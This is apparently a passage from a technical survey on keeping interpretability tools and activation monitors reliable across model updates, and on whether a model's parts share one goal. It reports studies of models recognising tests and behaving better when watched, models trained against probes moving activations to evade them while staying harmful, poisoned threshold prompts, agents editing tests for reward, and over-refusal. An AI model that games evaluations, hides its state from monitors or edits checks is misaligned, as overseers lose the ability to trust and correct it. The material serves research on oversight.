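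Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with exclusive sections of 5%, found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Turning it up produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and turning it down produced a more truthful answer. Steering the same way in Llama had almost no effect. They also found a feature behind copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B, a difference they hadn't known about. Turning it up made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

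Most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Researchers set the size of the exclusive sections, so the number of features in them doesn't measure how different two models are. The results also varied between training runs. The main Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, an American exceptionalism feature in four, and narrower political features in two or three. An exclusive feature doesn't imply an exclusive concept, since Llama may represent Chinese government positions in some other way. The researchers recommend the method for finding leads to test. In early experiments, it worked poorly for comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version.

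### Model diffing before a release

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes a simpler method that uses one SAE without retraining it. Anthropic trained the SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The company checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model.

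Anthropic ranked features by how much their average activity had risen on several sets of prompts. On scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, the ten features whose activity rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested couldn't explain the rise.

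To find out whether this mattered, Anthropic suppressed these and similar features. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some settings, though never more common than in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one scenario, the normal model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". With the fake-content feature suppressed, it used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The model therefore did well on the tests partly because it recognised them as tests, which the scores alone couldn't have shown.

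No features for deception or secrecy stood out in the comparison, but Anthropic calls these experiments "far from airtight". An SAE can only detect features in its own dictionary, and this one came from a snapshot taken before training ended. A feature that developed later and was rarely active would barely affect the reconstruction error, so the transfer check could miss it. Large increases aren't always important. On ordinary chat prompts, most of the largest involved conversation formatting.

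Anthropic compared several post-training checkpoints of the later Claude Opus 4.5 and inspected the ten features that rose most and the ten that fell most on each test. A feature for storytelling prose rose on tests of sabotage, blackmail and framing someone for a crime. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as stories, but Anthropic says the significance is unclear. The company also tracked hand-picked features during reinforcement learning and saw no substantial increase in those for deception or awareness of being tested.

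### Choosing a method and recognising the same part

The choice depends mainly on how much the two models have in common:

| Comparison | Method to start with | Check to add |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring snapshots of one training run | One SAE for all of them | Train another SAE on the last snapshot to look for missing features |
| Distant checkpoints of one run | BatchTopK crosscoder | Compare directions as well as norms |
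| Versions of a model before and after a broad update | Stage-wise diffing | Measure how far features turn when the model hasn't changed |
| A base model and a narrow fine-tune | Delta-Crosscoder | Steer with every candidate |
| Different architectures | Dedicated feature crosscoder | Repeat with several seeds and steer both models |

None of these methods establishes whether a part is still the same one. For oversight, the most useful criterion is whether the part's trigger and effect match those on record. If a feature still responds to the same texts and ablating it still has the same effect, the developer can treat it as the same part and record its new direction.

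Detecting that a feature has split requires comparing it with groups of features in the new model. Suppose the old malware feature is active on 1,000 tokens of a test set. In the new model, one feature is active on 400 of those tokens and another on 540 different ones, so together they cover 94% of the original tokens. Matching each feature with at most one other, as Stecher and colleagues do, would classify one of the two as the old feature and the other as new. If the old feature has split, ablating both should have the same effect as ablating the old feature did. If it doesn't, the two are active on most of the same tokens as the old feature but don't affect the model in the same way. A larger dictionary can also split a feature without any change in the model, so the developer should use dictionaries of the same size for both versions.

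In a merger, one new feature responds to the inputs that triggered two old ones, and ablating it impairs both of their functions. The double dissociation between those functions may then be gone, so a plan to remove one and keep the other needs new tests.

If the skill survives but ablating the part no longer affects it, the model has probably replaced the part, and the developer has to search for the replacement. If the skill itself has declined, the part may have faded, or later layers may be misreading it. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes in a small image model that learned five tasks in sequence and got worse at the earlier ones. They built a new classifier from the features' current directions, which should restore accuracy if misreading is the only problem. Accuracy recovered on the first task but hardly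 on the others, so fading was probably the main cause for those. If a developer tried this on a dangerous skill and the skill returned, they would know that the update had hidden it without removing it.

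## Keeping a monitor working after the model is updated

An update can also hide information from a monitor without removing it from the model. A stale monitor is a probe that such an update has made unreliable. Staleness is easy to miss because the probe still returns a score for every prompt.

### From a probe to an alarm

From the activations $h$ at one layer, a linear probe computes the score

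$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that harmful prompts score high and benign ones low. The developer also needs a threshold $T$, and can choose it by scoring a separate set of benign prompts and setting $T$ so that only 1% of them reach it. With 1,000 benign prompts, $T$ is about the tenth-highest score. The developer then freezes $w$, $b$ and $T$, and the alarm goes off whenever $s(h) \geq T$.

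The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting as half. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on $T$, so it can't show how many alarms users will see. The developer needs the false-alarm rate (the share of benign prompts that score $T$ or higher) and the detection rate (the share of harmful prompts that do) to work that out.

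### What an update does to a fixed boundary

Suppose the activations have only two coordinates, the probe reads the first one, and $T = 2$. The boundary is then a vertical line. Here are two possible updates:

| | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | (1, 0), (1, 2) | (3, 0), (3, 2) | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| First coordinate falls by 1.5 | (−0.5, 0), (−0.5, 2) | (1.5, 0), (1.5, 2) | 0 of 2 | 1 |
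| Coordinates swap | (0, 1), (2, 1) | (0, 3), (2, 3) | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |

The shift moves both harmful prompts across the boundary, although the two groups are as far apart as before. Lowering $T$ to 1 fixes the alarm. After the swap, no threshold works, because each group has scores of 0 and 2, but a line at 2 on the second coordinate still separates the groups perfectly. The developer can train a new probe or swap the coordinates back before applying the old one, which is called realignment.

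Real updates can turn the relevant direction by much less than this. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to each model's chat version and to a version trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on held-out prompts of the kind used in training.

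Simple geometry explains part of this. If the two groups are round clouds of equal size and the direction between them turns by $\theta$, the old probe keeps $\cos\theta$ of their separation. At 30 degrees that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The probes on the reasoning models did even better than this predicts, perhaps because some of the turning was in directions the probes don't use. A large change inside the model therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor is out of date.

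### How often probes go stale

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested whether four monitors still worked after routine updates to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The monitors were for detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private data, and prompts that a model should refuse.

Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. The other seven were fine-tunes with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan trained one add-on for general instructions, one for safety and one for removing private data, and tested each both as a separate add-on and merged into the model's weights. The seventh fine-tune used QLoRA, which trains the add-on on a quantized model.

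With six layers and five probes per layer, the design had 2,880 test cells. Three of the quantized versions weren't available for Gemma, which left 2,520. In each cell, Duan compared the frozen probe's AUC on the same held-out prompts before and after the update. He decided beforehand to call a fall of at least 0.05 a big drop and an AUC below 0.70 a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
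|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Merging the add-on made almost no difference to which cells dropped. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells also come from only eight training runs, four per model. The evidence is therefore less varied than one might expect from so many cells.

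The frequency of big drops depended as much on the monitor as on the update. They occurred in 7.9% of cells for refusal, 21.0% for high stakes, 35.9% for harmful requests and 57.1% for private data. These rates include the quantized models, which had big drops in only 16 cells across all four monitors. Among fine-tuned models alone, the private-data monitor must therefore have had big drops in at least 82% of cells. It was also the weakest monitor before the updates, with a median AUC of 0.85.

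Both models are small, and the high-stakes monitor uses synthetic prompts built from matched templates. But excluding that monitor makes the contrast sharper, with big drops in 2.5% of quantized cells, 48% of LoRA cells and 59% of QLoRA cells.

It is less certain that the refusal monitor is stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes on prompts from the same collection, XSTest, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on refusals. Ordinary probes lost an average of 0.048 to 0.081 AUC, while Duan's median loss for this monitor was 0.005. The two studies used different fine-tuning data, so a developer shouldn't exempt refusal monitors from testing.

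Part of the gap between Duan's and Tsatsos's results may come from the choice of layer. Tsatsos chose the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan weighted six fixed layers equally. Duan's big drops were concentrated in particular combinations of monitor and layer, so his rates may be too pessimistic for a harm monitor on a carefully chosen layer. Tsatsos didn't test a monitor for private data.

Duan also tried to repair the stale probes by realignment. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix $A$ that maps the new activations $h'$ onto the old ones, and applied the old probe to $Ah'$. Of the 216 cells in this experiment, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111.

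A repair only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. The private-data monitor returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harm monitor returned to at least 0.954, compared with 0.951. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse. This result and the success of retrained probes suggest that most of the information was still in the model but had moved.

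### When the threshold fails first

A check based on AUC would miss the shift in the two-coordinate example. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for such shifts in 16 public updates to models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained a harm probe on each old model, set $T$ for a 1% false-alarm rate, and froze the probe and $T$. They tested two of the updates twice, with different datasets, for a total of 18 tests.

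The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, which mostly compare a base model with its chat version. The other nine tests mostly involve updates to models that were already chat models. The rate at least doubled in two of those and fell by more than 90% in one. The first nine tests used raw text and the others mostly used chat formatting, so the difference may not be due to the type of update.

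In the worst case, the change from Mistral 7B to its chat version, the false-alarm rate on benign prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.006. Between two versions of the Mistral chat model, detection instead fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

A small shift in the benign scores can change the false-alarm rate a lot because the threshold $T$ is far out in their tail. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that $T = 2.33$ gives 1% false alarms. If an update raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, $T$ is only $(2.33 - 1)/1.2 = 1.11$ standard deviations above the mean, and the false-alarm rate is about 13%. If the harmful scores rise too, AUC may hardly change.

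Shire and Kim built a check on this idea. It estimates how many times higher the false-alarm rate is after the update:

$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores before (subscript 0) and after (subscript 1) the update, and $\bar\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve above $x$. The check flags an update if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of test and layer from the first group, the check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2%. Counting how many stored benign prompts reach $T$ worked about as well as the formula, catching 94% and clearing 89%.

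Choosing a new $T$ from the new model's scores on the stored benign prompts brought the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests of the first group. This doesn't necessarily restore detection. For the Mistral chat version, the probe with the new $T$ caught 35% of harmful prompts on one dataset, compared with 40% before the update.

A realigned probe still needs the reset. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map on 27 units. The false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 units with the more flexible map, and in 13 of them with a map limited to rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a probe therefore has to measure its false-alarm rate again.

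The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones chosen for their high scores, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The tenth-highest score then came from one of the planted prompts, so $T$ rose above every benign score.

### Monitors that read angles

Bakker and Louizos take a different approach, which is to give the probe an input that changes less between models. They choose several hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angle between its activation vector $h$ and each anchor's vector $a_i$:

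$$r_i = \arccos\left(\frac{h \cdot a_i}{\|h\|\,\|a_i\|}\right)$$

The list of angles is called a relative representation. If a prompt is at $(1, 0)$ and two anchors are at $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, the angles are 45 and 90 degrees. Rotating all three vectors together doesn't change the angles, but adding the same vector to all three usually does. The list also has the same length for every model. In the main version, the researchers first join the activations from all layers into one long vector, so nobody has to match layers between models.

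Researchers tested whether a safety probe trained on one model could detect unsafe answers from another, using six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On two datasets, probes trained and tested on the same model had AUCs of 0.949 and 0.875. Probes from another model, which they chose without labels from the target model, reached 0.864 and 0.836.

Some transfers failed. A probe that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct scored 0.52 when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing, although a probe trained on that model scored 0.79. An overseer who used the transferred probe without testing it might conclude that the model didn't contain this information. Safety probes also did worse on some newer models, although one dataset had so few unsafe answers that its estimates are unreliable.

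The results were better for updates to the same model. After refusal fine-tuning, the angle-based probes, which here combined six layers, lost 0.001 to 0.012 AUC on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes. On the 3-billion-parameter version, they lost 0.033 to 0.042, compared with 0.080 to 0.098.

The angles may not be the main reason for the six-layer angle-based probes' advantage. The ordinary probes each read one layer, and one-layer angle-based probes did worse than ordinary ones in every fine-tuned version of the 7B model. Recomputing the anchors with the updated model, which should cancel a shared rotation, didn't reliably help the six-layer probes. Testing an ordinary probe on the same six layers would show how much of the benefit comes from combining layers. The researchers judged the probes by AUC, which doesn't test a particular threshold, so a developer would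 still need to check the threshold after an update.

### A maintenance procedure

Before the update, the developer stores at least 1,000 benign prompts from the kind of traffic the monitor processes, and restricts who can change them. The developer also keeps labelled harmful prompts for every category the monitor covers, and saves the old model's activations on some unlabelled prompts for realignment.

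A full recheck of AUC and the false-alarm rate should follow any further training that changes the weights, including merged add-ons, minor version releases and short fine-tunes. In Shire and Kim's experiments with one Mistral model, fine-tuning on safety data moved the false-alarm rate over five times as far from its target as general fine-tuning did, and the shift was largest after only 25 steps. The first stage of post-training needs particular care. In OLMo 2 7B, the false-alarm rate rose almost sixfold at that stage, when the prompt format also changed, but only by about 5% at each of the next two. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a different kind of probe on the same model also changed most at the first stage, then levelled off.

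After quantization, counting false alarms and running a quick AUC test should be enough, unless either result has changed. Changes in batch size or arithmetic precision matter even less for monitors that read prompts. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that such changes altered only 0.076% of a probe's verdicts on identical prompts. For monitors that read the model's answers, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the generated text had diverged, because the probe was reading different words.

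A developer with a handful of monitors can recheck them all. If there are too many for that, private-data monitors should come first, since all three fine-tunes in Duan's repair experiment damaged them badly. Harm monitors should come next, especially after safety training. Duan also trained a predictor to estimate the risk of a big drop from facts available before the update, such as the layer and the probe's original AUC. Rechecking the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk caught more of the big drops than simpler ways of choosing did, by up to 38 percentage points. But the predictor had little advantage on a model it hadn't been trained on, so it can't be used to exempt a monitor from testing.

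The results of the recheck determine the repair:

| Result | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| AUC steady, false-alarm rate off target | Reset the threshold | One pass of the stored benign prompts through the new model |
| AUC down by 0.05 or more | Realign, then reset the threshold | The same unlabelled prompts through both models; no new labels |
| AUC still low after realignment | Retrain the probe and set a new threshold | Activations from the new model for about 1,000 or more labelled examples |

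The limit of 0.05 is Duan's convention, and a monitor that triggers automatic action may need a stricter one. Measuring false alarms also requires enough prompts. If the true rate is 1%, a fresh sample of 1,000 benign prompts will usually produce between 4 and 16 alarms, so 25 alarms would be a reason to make changes but 14 would not.

Realignment adds no computation when the monitor runs. Since $w \cdot (Ah') = (A^\top w) \cdot h'$, the realigned probe is a linear probe with different weights, and one map works for every probe on the same layer. Retraining takes about as little effort as realignment if the monitor reads prompts and the developer has kept the labelled ones. Realignment saves the most work when the labels describe the model's own answers, because the new model will write different answers and someone would have to label those. If the monitor reads an SAE feature instead of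 a probe, the developer first has to find the feature again in the new model.

A monitor can get worse at detecting one category of harm without a clear change in its overall figures. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the monitor to miss one type of harm. For one of the three types they targeted, three of five attempts succeeded without triggering the AUC rule or the false-alarm check. A separate set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed all three. Such a set works only for the categories it covers, and only if the attacker doesn't know what is in it.

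The procedure also assumes that nobody used the probe to train the new model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained to lower a frozen probe's harm score learned to move their activations to the harmless side of its boundary while still giving harmful answers. Continually updating the probe during training reduced the harmful behaviour, and a freshly trained probe could still detect harm afterwards. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that even when training leaves the internal signal readable, the answers can turn into long moralising passages or repeated refusals. After this kind of training, the developer should train a new probe from scratch and test the model's behaviour separately, whatever the old probe's score.

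## Asking whether the parts share one objective

A monitor that still works after an update can show that a part is active, but not what the activity is for. A part that writes attack code may only supply a skill, or it may push the model towards outcomes that the other parts don't promote.

The parts of a model share an objective in the sense that ordinary training adjusts all the weights to reduce a single number, the loss. But the finished model doesn't compute the loss when it answers a prompt.

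People who ask about a model's objective usually mean either a behavioural goal or a represented goal. A behavioural goal is an outcome that helps an observer predict the model's choices. A represented goal is a state inside the model that stands for an outcome and that the model uses to choose its actions.

Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its code passes a set of tests, and the agent starts editing the tests. "Make the tests pass" predicts the edits, so it fairly describes the agent's behavioural goal. But the agent may only have learned a habit of opening the test files whenever it sees an error message. If the developers lock those files, an agent with a represented goal should look for another way to make the tests pass, while an agent with the habit should keep trying to open them.

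*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides consistent errors similarly. One part is the gap between what the developers intended and what training rewarded, and the other is the gap between what training rewarded and what the model does. The agent that edits tests shows the first gap, because it does exactly what earned the reward. An agent that rewrote every program in its favourite language, even though this lowered its score, would show the second.

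### Separate skills and contradictory answers

Specialised skills are compatible with a single goal. Han and colleagues found largely separate neurons for formal and physical reasoning, but an agent building a bridge needs both. Disabling either set would make the agent worse at the task without changing its goal.

Parts can even contradict each other without having different goals. In January 2026, The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reported that Claude uses unconnected mechanisms to know that bananas are yellow and to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. It quoted Anthropic researcher Josh Batson, who compared Claude to a book that can praise pizza on one page and pasta on another without having a real opinion of its own.

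In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to say yes or no to the statement that a banana is yellow. They found that one set of attention heads responds when the colour and the object fit together, and another responds when they clash. When they weakened a "yellow" feature in the input to these heads and added a "red" one, the answer changed from yes to no. They had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the statement, but found no clear evidence that it did. The same heads helped to judge whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had worked out the sum first. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes heads with a similar role in four small open models.

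This doesn't show that the mechanisms are unconnected. The checking heads read "banana" features, which the model may also use when it names the colour. To show a double dissociation, researchers would need to disable the checking heads and ask Claude what colour bananas are, then disable whatever recalls the colour and ask Claude to check the statement. Kamath and colleagues do not report this pair of ablations, and they call their conclusion about the heads preliminary. In any case, mechanisms for recalling and checking facts can disagree while both help the model answer correctly.

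Newer evidence also points to coordination. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic identified a small internal workspace where Claude holds and manipulates ideas without putting them into words. Far more computation happens automatically beneath it. When Anthropic replaced "spider" with "ant" in this workspace, Claude's answer about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6, according to The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. So Claude has at least one place where information can guide several later steps. That doesn't settle whether its parts share a goal, since parts with conflicting goals could use the same workspace.

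For a model to have several goals, its parts would have to favour different outcomes when the options are the same, and each would have to determine the choice in some contexts. In a hypothetical coding agent that can release a program now or ask for a review, one part always adds 2 points for a review. Another adds 3 points for release when the prompt mentions a deadline and 1 point otherwise. The agent therefore releases the program when the prompt mentions a deadline and asks for a review when it doesn't.

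An agent with one goal could behave the same way, because a delay does more harm when there is a real deadline. To tell the two apart, a tester can mention a deadline that belongs to another project. That deadline doesn't change the harm from waiting, so an agent that weighs this harm should still ask for a review. If it releases the program anyway, the word "deadline" has probably triggered a separate disposition.

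### Preferences that become more coherent with scale

A model whose goals kept interfering with each other might make choices that fit no single ranking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, checked this in 23 models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then looked for a utility, a number for each outcome, that would explain the choices. In their formula, outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the model prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

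$$\Phi\big((\mu_x - \mu_y)/s\big), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The largest models had a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples, whereas random preferences would produce cycles in 25%. Linear probes predicted the utilities from the models' activations, and were more accurate in larger models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

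These results are good evidence against a jumble of unrelated preferences, but they reveal little about the number of parts. Suppose one part values outcomes A, B and C at 4, 1 and 0, and another values them at 0, 2 and 1. The parts disagree about which outcome is best, but their values sum to 4, 3 and 1, which gives a consistent ranking. Cycles can appear if the parts vote. With three parts that rank the outcomes ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A low cycle rate is therefore evidence against parts that decide by majority vote, but not against parts whose values are added together.

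The test also used much the same wording for every choice, so it couldn't show whether another context would produce a different ranking. One of the paper's findings suggests that it might. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly. A single goal that included appearing impartial could explain both the choices and the denial, but so could two dispositions that respond to different kinds of question.

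Averaging can also hide instability. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent. Larger models were more decisive even after this averaging, so the order of the options can't explain most of their choices. However, when Hägele and colleagues later asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same open question about being disconnected repeatedly, it responded differently nearly every time.

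### Drives that depend on the context

Shard theory, a proposal from AI safety researchers, predicts that a model's preferences will vary with context. Training strengthens whatever computations led to success in a particular situation, so the model ends up with many learned drives, called shards, and each situation activates some more than others. Human motivation is the main analogy. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people value food, friendship and status for their own sake, and the balance between these changes from hour to hour.

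Critics object that this may only describe an early stage. A very capable system might notice that its drives conflict and reorganise itself around something closer to a single goal. Supporters reply that the system might resist this because it would have to give up things it currently values, just as few people would agree to care about only one simple quantity. Critics answer that a system can keep its own drives and still build a successor with a single goal, as humans might.

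*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests how far context can override a goal. Four models from 2024 each managed a simulated stock portfolio with an explicit goal, such as maximising profit. They then received news articles and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as cutting emissions, but never an instruction to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its original goal. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

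When the prompt stated the profit goal without special emphasis, the drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted to some degree.

Context clearly mattered, but the experiment supports shard theory only indirectly, because the goals came from a prompt, whereas shards would come from training. Arike and colleagues also found that the agents drifted more as they became more prone to copying patterns from earlier in the text, so an agent that repeats its recent purchases may not have adopted the goal behind them.

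### Are the errors those of a goal or of a mess?

The "hot mess" hypothesis is that more intelligent systems become less coherent, so that no single goal describes their behaviour well. To test it, Hägele and colleagues gave models each task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

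Incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time, because its error is all bias, and 1 for a model that is right on average but makes a different mistake each time.

On science questions, programming tasks and multiple-choice safety questions, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter responses to the same question. The longer ones were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

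The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a function step by step. As the transformers got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

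Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If the squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and the variance falls from 2 to 1, incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. This is one reason the result doesn't contradict the preference study. Another is that Mazeika and colleagues mostly looked at short choices between outcomes, while the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues found grows over long chains of reasoning and action.

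A model that alternates between two stable goals would look incoherent on this measure. Suppose the intended outcome scores 1 and one particular unwanted outcome scores 0, and a model reaches each in half of its runs. Its average score is 0.5, so the squared bias and the variance are both 0.25, and its incoherence is 50%. Now suppose the unwanted outcome occurred in every run that mentioned a deadline and in no others. The variance within each group of runs is zero, which suggests a context-dependent disposition rather than noise. An overseer should therefore calculate incoherence separately for each context.

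The study's tasks also limit what it can show about harmful goals. All the measures of bias need a known target, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training objectives and intended objectives didn't differ meaningfully on their tasks. They worry that where the two do differ, consistent pursuit of the wrong objective will come to dominate as models improve.

### The Assistant and the network behind it

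Marks and colleagues offer another explanation of how a model could have fairly steady goals and still behave differently in some contexts. According to their persona selection model, the network learns to simulate many characters by learning to predict text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this account, the steady goals belong to the Assistant, and lapses occur when the context brings out a different character or when the network simulates the Assistant badly.

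One piece of evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned to write insecure code. When the training prompts asked for ordinary code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. This broader change didn't occur when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was the same, but someone who sabotages a program unasked is more likely to be malicious than someone who follows an instruction.

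In versions of GPT-4o with this kind of broad misalignment, researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues caution that features that remain from the original training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers will tend to find evidence for the persona model even when it is incomplete.

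They leave open whether anything outside the Assistant has goals. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. People often depict this agent as a "shoggoth", a fictional monster, behind a mask.

The intermediate possibility, a router that chooses which character the model plays, is especially awkward for an overseer. (Routers in mixture-of-experts models are something different.) Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies. Or it could usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know the answer, so a probe for lying might find nothing. The deception comes from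 the rule that selects Bob, even though neither character aims to deceive.

A coin-flip experiment shows how hard it is to choose between these views. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. The model was completing the user's words, not speaking as the Assistant. In one version, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant planning a mass poisoning, and the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it tended to favour the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, whereas the model before post-training usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

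The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text outside its replies. That counts against the view that the model only predicts what a typical user would write. But the network may have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to other characters. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

The network can already simulate agents before post-training begins, and adapting one is probably easier than learning a new kind of agency, so there is reason to expect most goals to belong to characters. But networks that started from random weights have learned to pursue victory in games, with no human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues think that much more post-training could therefore make goals outside the Assistant more likely. They didn't find that the persona model became worse at predicting behaviour when developers scaled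 up post-training substantially in 2025.

### Subagents as probability distributions

Lee and colleagues study when several agents could combine into one and all be better off. In the theory described earlier, each subagent scores an outcome by the log of the probability it assigns to that outcome. The combined agent's distribution is a weighted product of the subagents' distributions, formed by a method called logarithmic pooling.

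Take two subagents that assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) to outcomes A and B. With equal weights, the pooled distribution is proportional to

$$\left(\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6},\ \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.4}\right) \approx (0.735,\ 0.2)$$

which rescales to about (0.79, 0.21). To find out whether a subagent gains, compare its expected log score under its own distribution with its expected log score under the pool. For the first subagent, the score under its own distribution is

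$$0.9\ln 0.9 + 0.1\ln 0.1 \approx -0.33$$

Under the pool, the same two logarithms have weights of about 0.79 and 0.21, so the first subagent's score falls to −0.58. The second subagent's score rises from −0.67 to −0.60. Pooling makes A less likely than the first subagent would and more likely than the second would.

No choice of weights can make both subagents gain, because the pooled probability of A always lies between their individual probabilities. If both favour A, the one that favours it more strongly loses. If they favour different outcomes, both lose, because the pool moves away from what each favours. A subagent that is exactly indifferent can't gain or lose.

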